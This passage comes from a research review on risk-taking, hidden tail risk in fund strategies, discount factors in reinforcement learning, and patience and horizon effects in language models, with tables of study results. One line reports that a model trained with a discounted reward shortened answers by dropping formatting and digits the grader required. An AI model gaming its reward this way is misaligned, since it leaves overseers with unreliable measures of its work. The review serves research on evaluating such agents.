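Later studies raised doubts. John Beshears and colleagues found no effect in 2017 when they used more realistic returns and let them compound, or when they spread the experiment over a year with real investment funds. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, suspected that many earlier studies were too small to detect a weaker effect. They repeated the Gneezy–Potters experiment with 2,245 students and changed its features separately. The effect size is the difference in average investment between the two groups, measured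 in standard deviations:

| Possible returns per round | Money available | Rounds | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| +250% or −100% | New each round | 9 | 0.45 |
| +230% or −90% | New each round | 9 | 0.36 |
| +25% or −10% | New each round | 9 | 0.27 |
| +25% or −10% | New each round | 30 | 0.29 |
| +25% or −10% | Carried over | 9 | 0.28 |
| +25% or −10% | Carried over | 30 | 0.42 |

All six differences were statistically significant. In the last version, which most resembles real investing, students who decided every three rounds invested 12 percentage points more of their money. The fifth version used the same returns and compounding as Beshears and colleagues, who had found no effect.

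This is good evidence that the effect is real in short experiments. It is less clear how much it matters to ordinary savers, because the students typically spent ten minutes on the task and earned about €2.50. However, Schwaiger and colleagues cite a field experiment by Larson and colleagues that found the same pattern among professional traders. The design also changes two things at once, because participants who see results less often can't change their decision between results.

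### Strategies that look good until they fail

Frequent evaluation makes loss-averse investors avoid gambles with frequent small losses. It can also favour strategies that almost always make a small profit but occasionally lose a great deal, because most evaluation periods contain no loss.

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners to illustrate the problem. The fund sells put options, which oblige it to compensate buyers if the stock market falls below an agreed level, in this case about 7% below its current level. The fund keeps the price of the option if the market doesn't fall that far. Lo calculated what this strategy would have earned at actual market prices from 1992 to 1999:

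| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Investors often read a high value as a sign of skill, but the fund achieved one without any. Its two worst months were August and September 1998, when Russia's default on government debt shook financial markets, yet it finished that year up 87%. Some real funds did worse. The Economist's *Robert Merton and the effect of time on portfolio choice* (2019) notes that LTCM, a hedge fund Merton had co-founded, collapsed in 1998.

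Extending the record reduces uncertainty only slowly. Lo calculates that it takes 475 years of data to estimate, with a standard error of one percentage point, the probability of an event that happens in 5% of years. Seeing what the fund owns may not reveal the risk either. A second imaginary fund creates the same kind of risk by continually buying and selling ordinary shares, and its holdings look like a harmless strategy of buying when prices fall. Lo accepts that selling protection against disasters can be a legitimate business, as it is for insurers, who know the risk and hold reserves against it.

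In 2010 Dean Foster and Peyton Young analysed how managers could earn performance fees from strategies that usually make small gains but occasionally lose heavily. Suppose a manager without skill puts a fund in the safe asset and each year stakes all of it on a fair bet, which beats the safe return by 5% with probability 1/1.05, or about 95%, and otherwise loses everything. The bet adds nothing to investors' average return. But 86% of such managers have a perfect record after three years, 61% after ten years and 23% after 30. A manager who receives one fifth of the extra return collects about 1% of the fund every year until the bet loses.

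Foster and Young proved that no pay scheme based only on past returns can both reward skilled managers and screen out unskilled ones. Delaying bonuses or making managers repay them after a loss doesn't fully solve the problem unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. Judging by Lo's second fund, investors would have to understand the strategy as well as see the holdings.

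A manager's own patience also affects risk-taking. *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) presents a model in which even skilled managers may give up profitable strategies for hidden tail risk to look more skilled for a while. Impatient managers are more likely to do this. Makarov and Plantin propose long-term contracts that adjust payment dates to the manager's results. In *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance*, Ma, Tang and Gómez (2016) found that funds whose managers received performance-based pay did better afterwards, especially if pay depended on results over a longer period. This fits the theory, but better-run companies may also be more likely to choose such contracts.

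In the model in *The economics of hedge funds*, a risk-neutral manager who expects to keep earning fees borrows less after poor results, because closing the fund would end that income. The AI assistant with a small budget behaved the same way when it had many rounds left.

### Agents that maximise expected reward

Most of the portfolio proofs assume a concave utility, while a standard reinforcement learning agent maximises expected reward. If its reward is the money it gains, the agent accepts Samuelson's bet whether it is offered once or 100 times. In Merton's formula, its risk aversion A is close to zero, so it borrows as much as it can to buy the risky asset. It also stakes everything on the bet that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, for every γ and T.

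The horizon therefore doesn't change this agent's choice, but it greatly changes the result for the principal. After one round, the principal has 1.5 or 0.6. After 100 rounds, at least half of the runs have lost more than 99% of the money. A longer training horizon can't prevent this, because the agent's objective counts the rare enormous gains in full.

Changing the reward can make the agent more cautious. If the designer rewards the agent for the change in the logarithm of its wealth in each round, the agent stakes 25%. The same stake is best in every round, whatever γ or T is, because the agent's bets don't affect its later opportunities. For still more caution, the designer has to choose a more concave reward, such as −1 divided by final wealth, which leads to a stake of about 12.5%.

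The effect of evaluation periods also depends on the shape of the reward. An agent that simply adds up its gains and losses behaves the same however the designer groups them. But suppose the designer, hoping to make the agent careful, multiplies every loss by 2.5. The agent refuses all of Samuelson's bets if the designer does this after each flip, but accepts all 100 if the designer does it only to the total after 100 flips. The timing of the reward calculation therefore acts as a risk attitude, even though γ and T stay the same.

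An agent can take on hidden tail risk without having a concave utility function. It will sell protection against a disaster if the disaster falls after its horizon, or if its reward leaves out part of the loss. Even with the right horizon and reward, it may do so if the disaster is missing from its training data. An event with a 1% chance each month is absent from 38% of eight-year records. An agent that learned from such a record could not know that the premiums were payment for a risk.

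## Experiments that vary the discount factor in reinforcement learning

Researchers often train agents at several values of the discount factor γ, usually to find the one with the best average score. They can't tell from an average whether γ changed the spread of outcomes. Even if the spread changed, the cause could be poor learning rather than a different choice of gambles.

### A hedging experiment

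The seller of a call option has to pay the buyer if a stock rises above an agreed price, and can hedge this risk by holding some of the stock. Fathi and Hientzsch (2023), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents*, trained two kinds of agent to hedge a 30-day option on a simulated stock. If P is the profit in one step, the agent's cost for that step is

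−P + (λ/2)P²

where λ sets its aversion to risk. One kind of agent used DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns to estimate future costs and adjusts the policy to reduce the estimate. The other, deep-MVH, simulates whole episodes and adjusts the policy directly to reduce their total cost.

Fathi and Hientzsch set γ to 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999, left out trading costs, and plotted histograms of the final hedging results. The deep-MVH histograms kept a similar shape, with differences within the method's usual variation, but the DDPG histograms changed shape as γ approached 1. The histograms are direct evidence about the whole outcome distribution, but Fathi and Hientzsch did not report a variance, a CVaR or a test for modes at each γ.

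The change probably doesn't reflect a different risk attitude. Without trading costs, the agent can change its holding freely at every step, and its trades don't affect the stock price. Its current choice therefore doesn't affect later costs, so the same policy is optimal at every γ. But γ does affect DDPG's estimates of future costs. DDPG also learned from only 5,000 episodes, while deep-MVH received 50,000 new ones in each of 100 rounds of training. Noisy learning would explain why only the DDPG results changed shape, but so might chance differences between training runs.

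Raising λ, the stated risk aversion, had the expected effect. The results became less spread out, more noticeably for deep-MVH.

### Trading more or less often

When trading costs money, γ can change how often an agent trades. Théate and Ernst (2020), in *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading*, trained agents that decided once a day whether to bet on or against a stock. They found that an intermediate γ worked best, and that a low γ made the agent change its position less often because it pays the trading cost immediately and earns the gain later. They also argue that a γ close to 1 prevents excessive trading, which seems to contradict the finding about low γ. They give no figures for each γ.

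Both effects are possible. Suppose every change of position costs 1. One opportunity earns 0.2 a day for ten days, starting today. A second earns 1.8 today, but the agent has to pay another 1 tomorrow to switch back.

| γ | Ten-day opportunity, after costs | One-day opportunity, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The impatient agent takes only the one-day opportunity and the patient agent takes only the ten-day one. A lower γ can therefore increase or reduce trading, depending on which kind of opportunity is more common.

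Trading less often also does not necessarily reduce risk. In Théate and Ernst's test on Apple shares, an investor who bought and held would have lost as much as 38.5% from the highest point, while the trained agent, which traded actively, lost at most 17.3% from its peak in a typical run.

*Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (He, 2026) tested γ at 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 and found no clear effect on cumulative returns or the Sharpe ratio. The paper suggests that the 200-day task may have been too short for γ to matter. But the effective horizon ranged from 2 to 100 days, so γ could still have affected the results. A more likely reason is that the simulated price followed a random walk. No strategy has an expected profit in such a market, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer one position to another at any γ.

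The measures were also unsuited to detecting a change in risk. If the expected profit is zero, the expected cumulative return is zero and the Sharpe ratio averages close to zero, whether the agent holds one share or a hundred. The experiment could therefore have missed a large change in the spread of returns.

### A claim about risk in materials science

Trukhan, Mazhnik and Oganov (2025), in *Acceleration of Crystal Structure Relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that a small discount factor "motivates the Agent to take more risks". Their agents move the atoms of a simulated crystal until the forces between them are nearly zero. The experiments compare the number of steps and the remaining forces, but don't test the claim about risk. After the starting positions are drawn, the atoms respond to each move without any randomness, so the task contains no gambles that could reveal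 a risk attitude.

In these results, the best γ depended on how the agent explored. With little noise added during training, agents trained with the TD3 algorithm needed an average of 11 steps at γ = 0.9 and 14.5 at γ = 0.9999. With much more noise, they needed 30 steps at γ = 0.9 and 20.4 at γ = 0.9999. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best points on averaged learning curves. Most of the differences are also small compared with the variation between training runs.

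That variation didn't follow a single pattern either. In one TD3 setting, the standard deviation of the largest remaining force was ten times as high at γ = 0.9 as at γ = 0.9999. With another algorithm, SAC, and strong exploration, it was about five times as high at γ = 0.9999 as at γ = 0.9. Neither figure measures how much a single trained agent's results vary.

### Why a lower γ can improve learning

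In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain why a lower γ can help an agent that plans with an inaccurate model. They treat the problem as a form of overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the data.

"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" (Jiang et al., 2015) counts how many policies could be optimal for a given set of rewards if the environment's dynamics were unknown. When the discount factor γ is 0, there is normally only one, which always takes the highest immediate reward. The number of candidate policies never falls as γ rises. With 10 states and two actions, it normally grows to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies as γ approaches 1. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one looks best only because of errors in the agent's model of the environment.

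Jiang and colleagues then prove a bound on the value that the agent loses. Let h = 1/(1−γ) be the agent's effective horizon and hₑ = 1/(1−γₑ) the principal's. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the bound simplifies to

R(hₑ − h) + 2Rh²ε

where

ε = √(ln(2·S·A·N/δ) / (2n))

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. The bound holds with probability at least 1−δ. The first term is the bound that Hu and colleagues quote on the loss from short-sightedness, and falls as h rises. The second term bounds the loss from the inaccurate model and grows with the square of h.

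If we set N to its maximum of 1,024 and δ to 5%, the bound for the 10-state task is lowest at a horizon of h = 10 when n is about 10,900, and at h = 100 when n is about 1.1 million. So a horizon ten times as long requires about a hundred times as much data.

The bound predicts the right direction but greatly overstates the size of the effect. Jiang and colleagues tested 1,000 random tasks of this size with γₑ = 0.99. For their largest datasets, which had about 25 samples for each state and action, the bound is lowest at γ = 0. In the experiments, the best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Similarly, in a planner that simulates possible futures before each move, an intermediate planning depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

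All these results are averages. Jiang and colleagues also show that a designer can choose γ well by cross-validation, which tests each policy on data held back from training. But cross-validation, too, selects the γ with the best average result, and it can't detect a rare loss that is missing from the data.

### Tests with robots and fixed datasets

Amit and colleagues tested different values of the discount factor γ on simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of training experience. A γ of about 0.99 worked best with the full 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with less experience. In their small grid worlds, lowering γ helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the process moved slowly between parts of the grid. It helped less when some states were rare in the data, which is a drawback for safety because dangerous states are often rare.

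Their proof that a lower γ acts as a penalty on large value estimates also works in reverse. Suppose a designer keeps γₑ but adds a penalty of weight w on the square of each estimate. Where the estimates settle, they satisfy

(1 + 2w)V = r + γₑV′

with V′ standing for the average value of the next state. Dividing by 1 + 2w gives the equation of an agent with smaller rewards and a discount factor of γₑ/(1 + 2w). At γₑ = 0.99, a penalty of only 0.01 has the same effect as lowering γ to 0.971. In the late-loss task, where the agent switches at 0.980, this penalty would be enough to make it take the risky option. A designer who never touches γ can therefore still make the agent less patient.

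Hu and colleagues studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset and can't gather more experience. The table gives scores, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, for an algorithm called TD3+BC on two simulated walking robots:

| Robot and training data | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, 50 runs of medium quality | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker2d, the same plus 100 noisy runs | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper, 50 runs of medium quality | 52.5 | 51.0 |
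| Hopper, the same plus 100 noisy runs | 1.5 | 46.3 |

Lowering γ reduced performance when the data were clean but prevented a collapse when they were noisy. On a third robot, HalfCheetah, it made little difference. Hu and colleagues also tried an algorithm without the usual safeguards for fixed datasets, so a lower γ was the only form of pessimism. On a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, the algorithm's score rose from 3.6 at γ = 0.99 to 97.1 at γ = 0.95.

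These are large effects on the mean, but the only measure of spread Hu and colleagues report is the standard deviation across three training runs. So a score of 46.6 could mean the robot usually does moderately well, or that it does very well in half its episodes and falls over immediately in the rest.

### When the agent can't see everything

Noisy or incomplete observations are another reason to use a lower γ. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, created 10,000 random tasks with 10 states and merged states so that the agent could no longer tell them apart. As γ increased, the optimal policy tended to stop changing at a lower value when fewer distinct observations were left. In the extreme case where the agent always sees the same thing, its actions can't change what it observes or does next, so it may as well choose the highest immediate reward.

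Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a reward of 1 for each step, up to 500 steps. They used five values of γ from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. With perfect sensors, agents with the highest γ did best. With moderate noise, agents with a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise the agents failed at every γ. The theory predicts an advantage for shorter horizons under noise, but the experiment can't show whether the optimal policy changed or learning became easier.

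### Three kinds of variance

Lefebvre and Durand divide the agent's loss into "bias" and "variance". Their variance is the part of the loss that comes from planning with an inaccurate model. It has nothing directly to do with whether a trained agent's outcomes are spread out. Three different quantities are easy to confuse here:

- The variance of an estimate is how much a learned value would change if the agent had received different data. A lower γ usually reduces it.
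- The variance between training runs is how much the average outcomes of separately trained copies differ.
- The variance between episodes is how much the outcomes of one trained copy differ. This is the risk that a principal takes when using that copy.

A lower γ can reduce the first two and increase the third. In the late-loss task, every copy trained at γ = 0.97 might learn to take the risky option. The copies would then all make the same choice, but each one's total over 200 steps would have a standard deviation of 99.

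If an experimenter pools the episodes of many copies, the total variance is the average variance within copies plus the variance of the copies' means. The pooled standard deviation is 200 steps if half of the copies always balance the pole for 500 steps and the other half always manage 100, but it is also 200 if every copy has an even chance of 500 or 100 in each episode. The principal can test the copies and keep a good one only in the first case, because in the second every copy is equally unreliable.

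Copies of the same agent can perform very differently. Théate and Ernst trained their agent 50 times on Tesla shares. Its average Sharpe ratio was 0.62, but the run they examined in detail achieved only 0.26. An experimenter who trained one copy at each γ could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of discounting.

The studies differ in which kind of variation they report for each γ:

| Study | Values of γ | What it reports for each γ |
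|---|---|---|
| Fathi and Hientzsch | 0.95 to 0.999 | Histograms of outcomes, without tail measures |
| Théate and Ernst | Not stated | A description, without figures |
| He | 0.5 to 0.99 | Cumulative return and Sharpe ratio |
| Trukhan and colleagues | 0.9 to 0.9999 | Means and spread between training runs |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0 to 0.99 | Average loss |
| Amit and colleagues | Up to 0.999 for robots | Averages with confidence intervals |
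| Hu and colleagues | Mostly 0.95 and 0.99 | Means and spread across three training runs |
| Lefebvre and Durand | 0 to 0.98 | Mean and one pooled standard deviation |

Amit and colleagues tested each of 20 copies on 1,000 new episodes, enough to separate variance between copies from variance between episodes. But a confidence interval around an average mainly shows how precisely the experimenters know that average, so it narrows as they add copies, even if each copy's outcomes remain just as risky.

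### Training with a discount and scoring without one

Amit and colleagues trained their robots with γ below 1 but scored them on the undiscounted sum of rewards, as researchers do with Atari agents. That score makes sense if the principal values rewards at every step equally.

A change in the score can therefore come from a change in the agent's objective or in how well the agent learned it. Suppose that two agents both take the risky option in the late-loss task. The first, trained at γ = 0.97, has a discounted return of 37.8, the highest possible at that γ, so it learned its objective perfectly. The second, trained at γ = 0.99, has a discounted return of 75.4 out of a possible 100, so it learned badly. The principal gets the same outcomes from both, but more training would help only the second agent.

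Experimenters should score every agent both with its training discount and without discounting to tell these cases apart. A low discounted score suggests a learning problem, while a high discounted score with a low undiscounted one suggests the wrong objective.

If a lower γ raises the undiscounted score, better learning is a likely reason, since lowering γ usually moves the objective further from the score. The optimal policy for a low γ can also score higher, as in the 12-step task by van Seijen and colleagues, where it collected more reward before time ran out. In either case, the average can rise whether or not the worst episodes improve.

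### A design that would isolate the effect

An experiment could separate these causes with three small tasks in which both options have the same undiscounted mean:

| Task | Steady option | Gamble | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late loss, over 200 steps | 0.65 per step | 1.5 per step, with a 1% chance of ending the run each time | Gamble below γ ≈ 0.992, steady option above |
| Late gain | 20 now | 40 or nothing after 20 steps, at even odds | Steady option at every γ below 1 |
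| Same date | 20 after 20 steps | 40 or nothing after 20 steps, at even odds | No preference at any γ |

In the first task, both options average about 130 over 200 steps, but the steady one has no spread and the gamble has a standard deviation of 99. Agents should train without a time limit here, so that a cut-off doesn't add an incentive to gamble.

In the second task, the gamble is worth 7.2 at γ = 0.95 and 19.6 at γ = 0.999. An agent that learns imperfectly should therefore choose the gamble more often as γ approaches 1. Raising γ should make outcomes vary less in the first task and more in the second.

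The third task is the control. In this task, discounting multiplies the value of both options by the same factor, so any consistent effect of γ on the agents' choices must come from learning.

The experimenter could train 50 copies of the agent at each of γ = 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999. If about half of the copies choose the gamble, the standard error of that share is about seven percentage points, which is small enough to detect a clear switch. Value estimates grow with the effective horizon, so the experimenter should tune the learning rate separately for each γ, with equal effort and on copies excluded from the results.

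The experimenter should then repeat the whole experiment with ten and a hundred times as much training data. More data should shrink the differences caused by noisy learning but not those caused by the objective. Because the tasks are small, the experimenter can also calculate the optimal policy at each γ and count how many copies found it.

After training, each copy should run for 10,000 episodes without further learning, so that even the worst 1% contains 100 outcomes. The experimenter would record undiscounted outcomes and report the mean, the variance within and between copies, and CVaR for the worst 10% and 1%. For detecting more than one mode, a plain count of each outcome is safer than Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the nearest one with a single peak. The dip test assumes continuous outcomes, but many episodes in these tasks end with exactly the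 same total. With either method, the experimenter should check each copy separately, because pooling copies that learned different policies can create peaks that no single copy has.

The same measurements would work on larger tasks, such as the simulated robots that Amit and colleagues used. Nobody can calculate the optimal policy for these tasks or match the means in advance. The experimenter could instead take agents that were trained with different values of γ but achieved the same average score, and check whether their worst episodes differ.

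## Patience and horizon effects in language models

A language model can look impatient for several unrelated reasons. Its developers may have discounted its reward during training, it may give impatient answers to questions about money, or it may act differently when it has little time left. These involve different units of time. The training discount applies per token, the questions about money concern days or months, and the time left in a simulated business is measured on the simulation's calendar. A model trained to reach its answers in fewer tokens could still prefer $110 next month to $100 today.

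### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained four language models to solve mathematics problems with the reward γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens before a correct answer. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes shortened its responses by leaving out formatting that the automatic grader required or by dropping zeros from long numbers.

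The table compares models trained with and without the discount. The last three rows use tests that are harder than GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ below 1 | Mean tokens, γ = 1 | Mean tokens, γ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
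| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

In all twelve of Ayoub and colleagues' comparisons, discounting shortened responses by 13% to 43% and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points. The 5.3-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two of the test's 30 problems.

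The way they chose γ partly explains the steady accuracy. They tried several values, kept those whose training accuracy was at least as high as without discounting, and reported the one with the shortest responses. The results therefore show that a suitable γ exists, but not that every γ below 1 preserves accuracy. In a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ reliably shortened responses but could reduce accuracy.

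Suppose one method takes 500 tokens and is right 90% of the time, and another takes 100 tokens and is right 80% of the time. The longer method earns more discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.9997, which is an effective horizon of about 3,400 tokens. With an effective horizon of 1,000 tokens, twice the length of the longer method, the model would still earn more by using the less accurate one.

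### Accuracy, then length, then spread

Ayoub and colleagues also prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy first maximises accuracy and then, among equally accurate policies, minimises the average length of successful answers. Because γᴷ also rewards variation in length, the third priority is the largest spread of lengths. This third priority matters little when γ is very close to 1, because exact ties are rare. At a lower γ, all three trade off against each other.

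The experiments can't confirm or refute this prediction, because Ayoub and colleagues report average lengths but not their spread. They also had each model always write its most probable next token, which would have hidden much of the effect because repeated answers to the same question would hardly differ.

The training algorithm can also change how strongly a discount acts. Ayoub and colleagues used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the differences by the group's standard deviation. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) point out in *Learning When to Think* that this division exaggerates small differences in length when every answer in the group is correct.

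For example, at γ = 0.9999, correct answers of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens earn 0.905 and 0.896. If these are the only two answers in the group, dividing by the standard deviation turns the rewards into +1 and −1, the same as for one right and one wrong answer. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't help, because the division cancels the change. The division stretches all differences within a group by the same factor, so it strengthens the pressure for short answers without making variable lengths more attractive relative to short ones. Kassenaar and colleagues left the division out.

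### Choosing how much to think

Kassenaar and colleagues gave a small reasoning model a choice that resembles a gamble. Before starting a problem, the model commits to almost no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. A correct answer earns up to 1.3 with almost no reasoning, up to 1.2 with brief reasoning and exactly 1 with long reasoning. Each of the two shorter modes has its own discount factor. During training, an answer that exceeds the mode's token limit counts as wrong.

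These rewards favour giving up some accuracy for shorter reasoning. A correct answer after 256 tokens in the shortest mode earns 1.25. A model that maximises expected reward should therefore choose this mode if it has more than an 80% chance of being right, even if long reasoning would guarantee a correct answer.

On a set of 500 MATH problems, accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.6% for the original model to 78.2%, while the average response shrank from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens. The model mostly chose the shortest mode for the easiest problems and long reasoning for the hardest, which suggests that it was judging difficulty and not simply taking chances. The result doesn't isolate the effect of discounting, because Kassenaar and colleagues removed the discounts and the bonuses for the last third of training. The token limits and a separate term that encouraged a balance between the modes then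 kept all three in use. The paper's measures of variation compare three training runs, so they don't show how much one trained model's response lengths vary.

### Giving up too soon

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, found problems at both ends of the range of the discount factor γ. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for each correct answer, two models reasoned for longer and longer until they reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Their accuracy then fell because they ran out of space before giving an answer.

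To control the length, Yeo and colleagues used a reward that depends on it and added a penalty for repetition. They gave the two rewards separate discount factors. The following results are for Llama 3.1 8B, with the discount factor for the repetition penalty fixed at 0.99:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
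| γ = 1 for correctness | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| γ = 0.999 for correctness | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| γ = 0.99 for correctness | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

After training at γ = 0.99, the model did worse on all four tests than it had before training. It also abandoned approaches sooner. Yeo and colleagues measured this by counting how often the model wrote "alternatively," which it did more often as γ fell.

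They attribute this to a low γ undervaluing intermediate steps. Their discount reduces each token's share of the reward according to its distance from the end, whereas γᴷ lowers the reward for a long answer but gives every token in it the same signal. At γ = 0.99, a token written 500 tokens before the end receives less than 1% of the reward, so a useful step early in a long solution gets almost no credit.

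This resembles the late-gain task, in which an impatient agent refuses a gamble because its payoff comes late. But the penalties for wrong answers may also have contributed. A wrong answer lost up to 10 points, and discounting shrinks later penalties, so a model that is likely to be wrong can reduce its penalty by trying one approach after another. Weak learning is another possible cause, because early tokens receive too little signal for training to improve them much. Yeo and colleagues report average accuracy for each γ, so it isn't clear whether the low-γ models failed on the same problems every time or became less reliable on all of them.

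They describe another of their results as "a kind of trained risk aversion". The model reasoned for longer before answering when the reward for a correct answer was lower relative to the penalty for a wrong one. With +2 for a correct short answer and −10 for a wrong one, the model has to be at least 83% sure before answering has a positive expected reward. With +10 and −10, the threshold is 50%. An agent that maximises expected reward would also become more careful under these rewards, so the model's attitude to gambles with equal mean rewards need not have changed.

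### What models say about waiting

Researchers measure the patience that models express by giving them questions designed for people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The answers provide an estimate of k in the hyperbolic formula A/(1+kD), which gives the present value of an amount A received after D days.

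For people, k was about 0.013. For the models it was three to eight times lower, or about 0.0016 to 0.0043:

| k | Present value of $100 in 30 days | Present value of $100 in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.013 (people) | $72 | $30 |
| 0.0043 (least patient models) | $89 | $56 |
| 0.0016 (most patient models) | $95 | $78 |

These estimates depend on how the model answers. When two models wrote out their reasoning first, the one with 4 billion parameters became more biased towards immediate payments, while the one with 8 billion became more patient.

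The shape of the discount curve is also uncertain. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other amounts up to five years later fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit tends to be better for larger models. But this trend is based only on models whose answers were consistent enough to produce a curve.

Some models don't meet that condition. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) estimated how the chance of choosing a later payment depends on the delay and on how much larger the later payment is. Qwen3-4B, which reasoned before each answer, needed less extra money to choose the later payment when the delay was longer, so it discounted in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B needed more, as expected, but it discounted only weakly over short delays.

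### Why stated patience may not predict action

A model may give stable answers about a preference without being able to use that preference to make a decision. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this with 960 investment questions that offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger amount in ten years. Some versions required the money to arrive within one to five years, so only the six-month option met the deadline.

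Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gave the same answer regardless of the order of the options. With a deadline of one to five years, it chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending mostly on which option came first. Of the 30 models tested, only some of the more capable ones, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

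A model that ignores a stated deadline can't have a meaningful attitude to risk near the end of a task. If an experimenter tells a model that it has three rounds left and its gambles don't change, the experimenter has learned nothing about how it responds to short horizons, because it may not have used the number.

The questions may not measure patience either. A person who can borrow and save at the market interest rate should take whichever payment is worth more at that rate, however patient they are. A model that does this calculation shows that it knows about interest. A delayed payment may also never arrive, so choosing the immediate one could reflect caution rather than impatience.

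The model also never receives the money. In an example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote in its reasoning that it should answer "Indifferent" because it couldn't receive either amount, but then chose $30.

Researchers could learn more by training copies of a model with different values of γ, giving each copy the same questionnaire, and then having it choose between quick and slow methods in a real task. If γ changed their choice of method but not their answers, the questionnaire would be a poor guide to the effects of discounted training.

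### Risk attitudes without a deadline

Before testing how the horizon affects a model's choices, an experimenter needs to know how the model treats gambles when the horizon plays no role. Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble whose mean was 5% to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning enabled, Qwen3-4B was close to risk-neutral, switching sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble had the higher mean. It also treated the stated probabilities almost exactly as given and showed little of the loss aversion common in people.

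This applies only when the model knows the odds. When it had to choose between a gamble with a known 50% chance and one with unknown odds, it strongly preferred the known one. A model can therefore be risk-neutral in a test with stated probabilities but look cautious in a business simulation, where it has to learn the odds.

Wording can also have a large effect. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds were. When they told it to act angry, it accepted more gambles whose average payoff was below the sure amount. Altering the model's internal activity directly produced smaller, more gradual changes. An experiment on survival should therefore describe bankruptcy in the same neutral words at every horizon. Otherwise, the model might react to an alarming description rather than to the number of rounds left.

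Without reasoning, models also more often violated basic requirements of consistent choice, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Estimating a risk attitude from choices that contradict each other makes little sense.

### Running a company for 500 days

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had 16 language models each run a simulated software company for up to 500 simulated days. Each company starts with $1 million and no customers. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development and negotiates with large customers. Its score is its final cash balance, and the run stops early if its cash falls below zero. Many decisions cost money immediately and pay off weeks later.

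Each model had three runs. Overall, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table shows half of the models:

| Model | Bankruptcies in three runs | Final cash in best run | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,000 | 500 |
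| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $44,000 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 | 401 |
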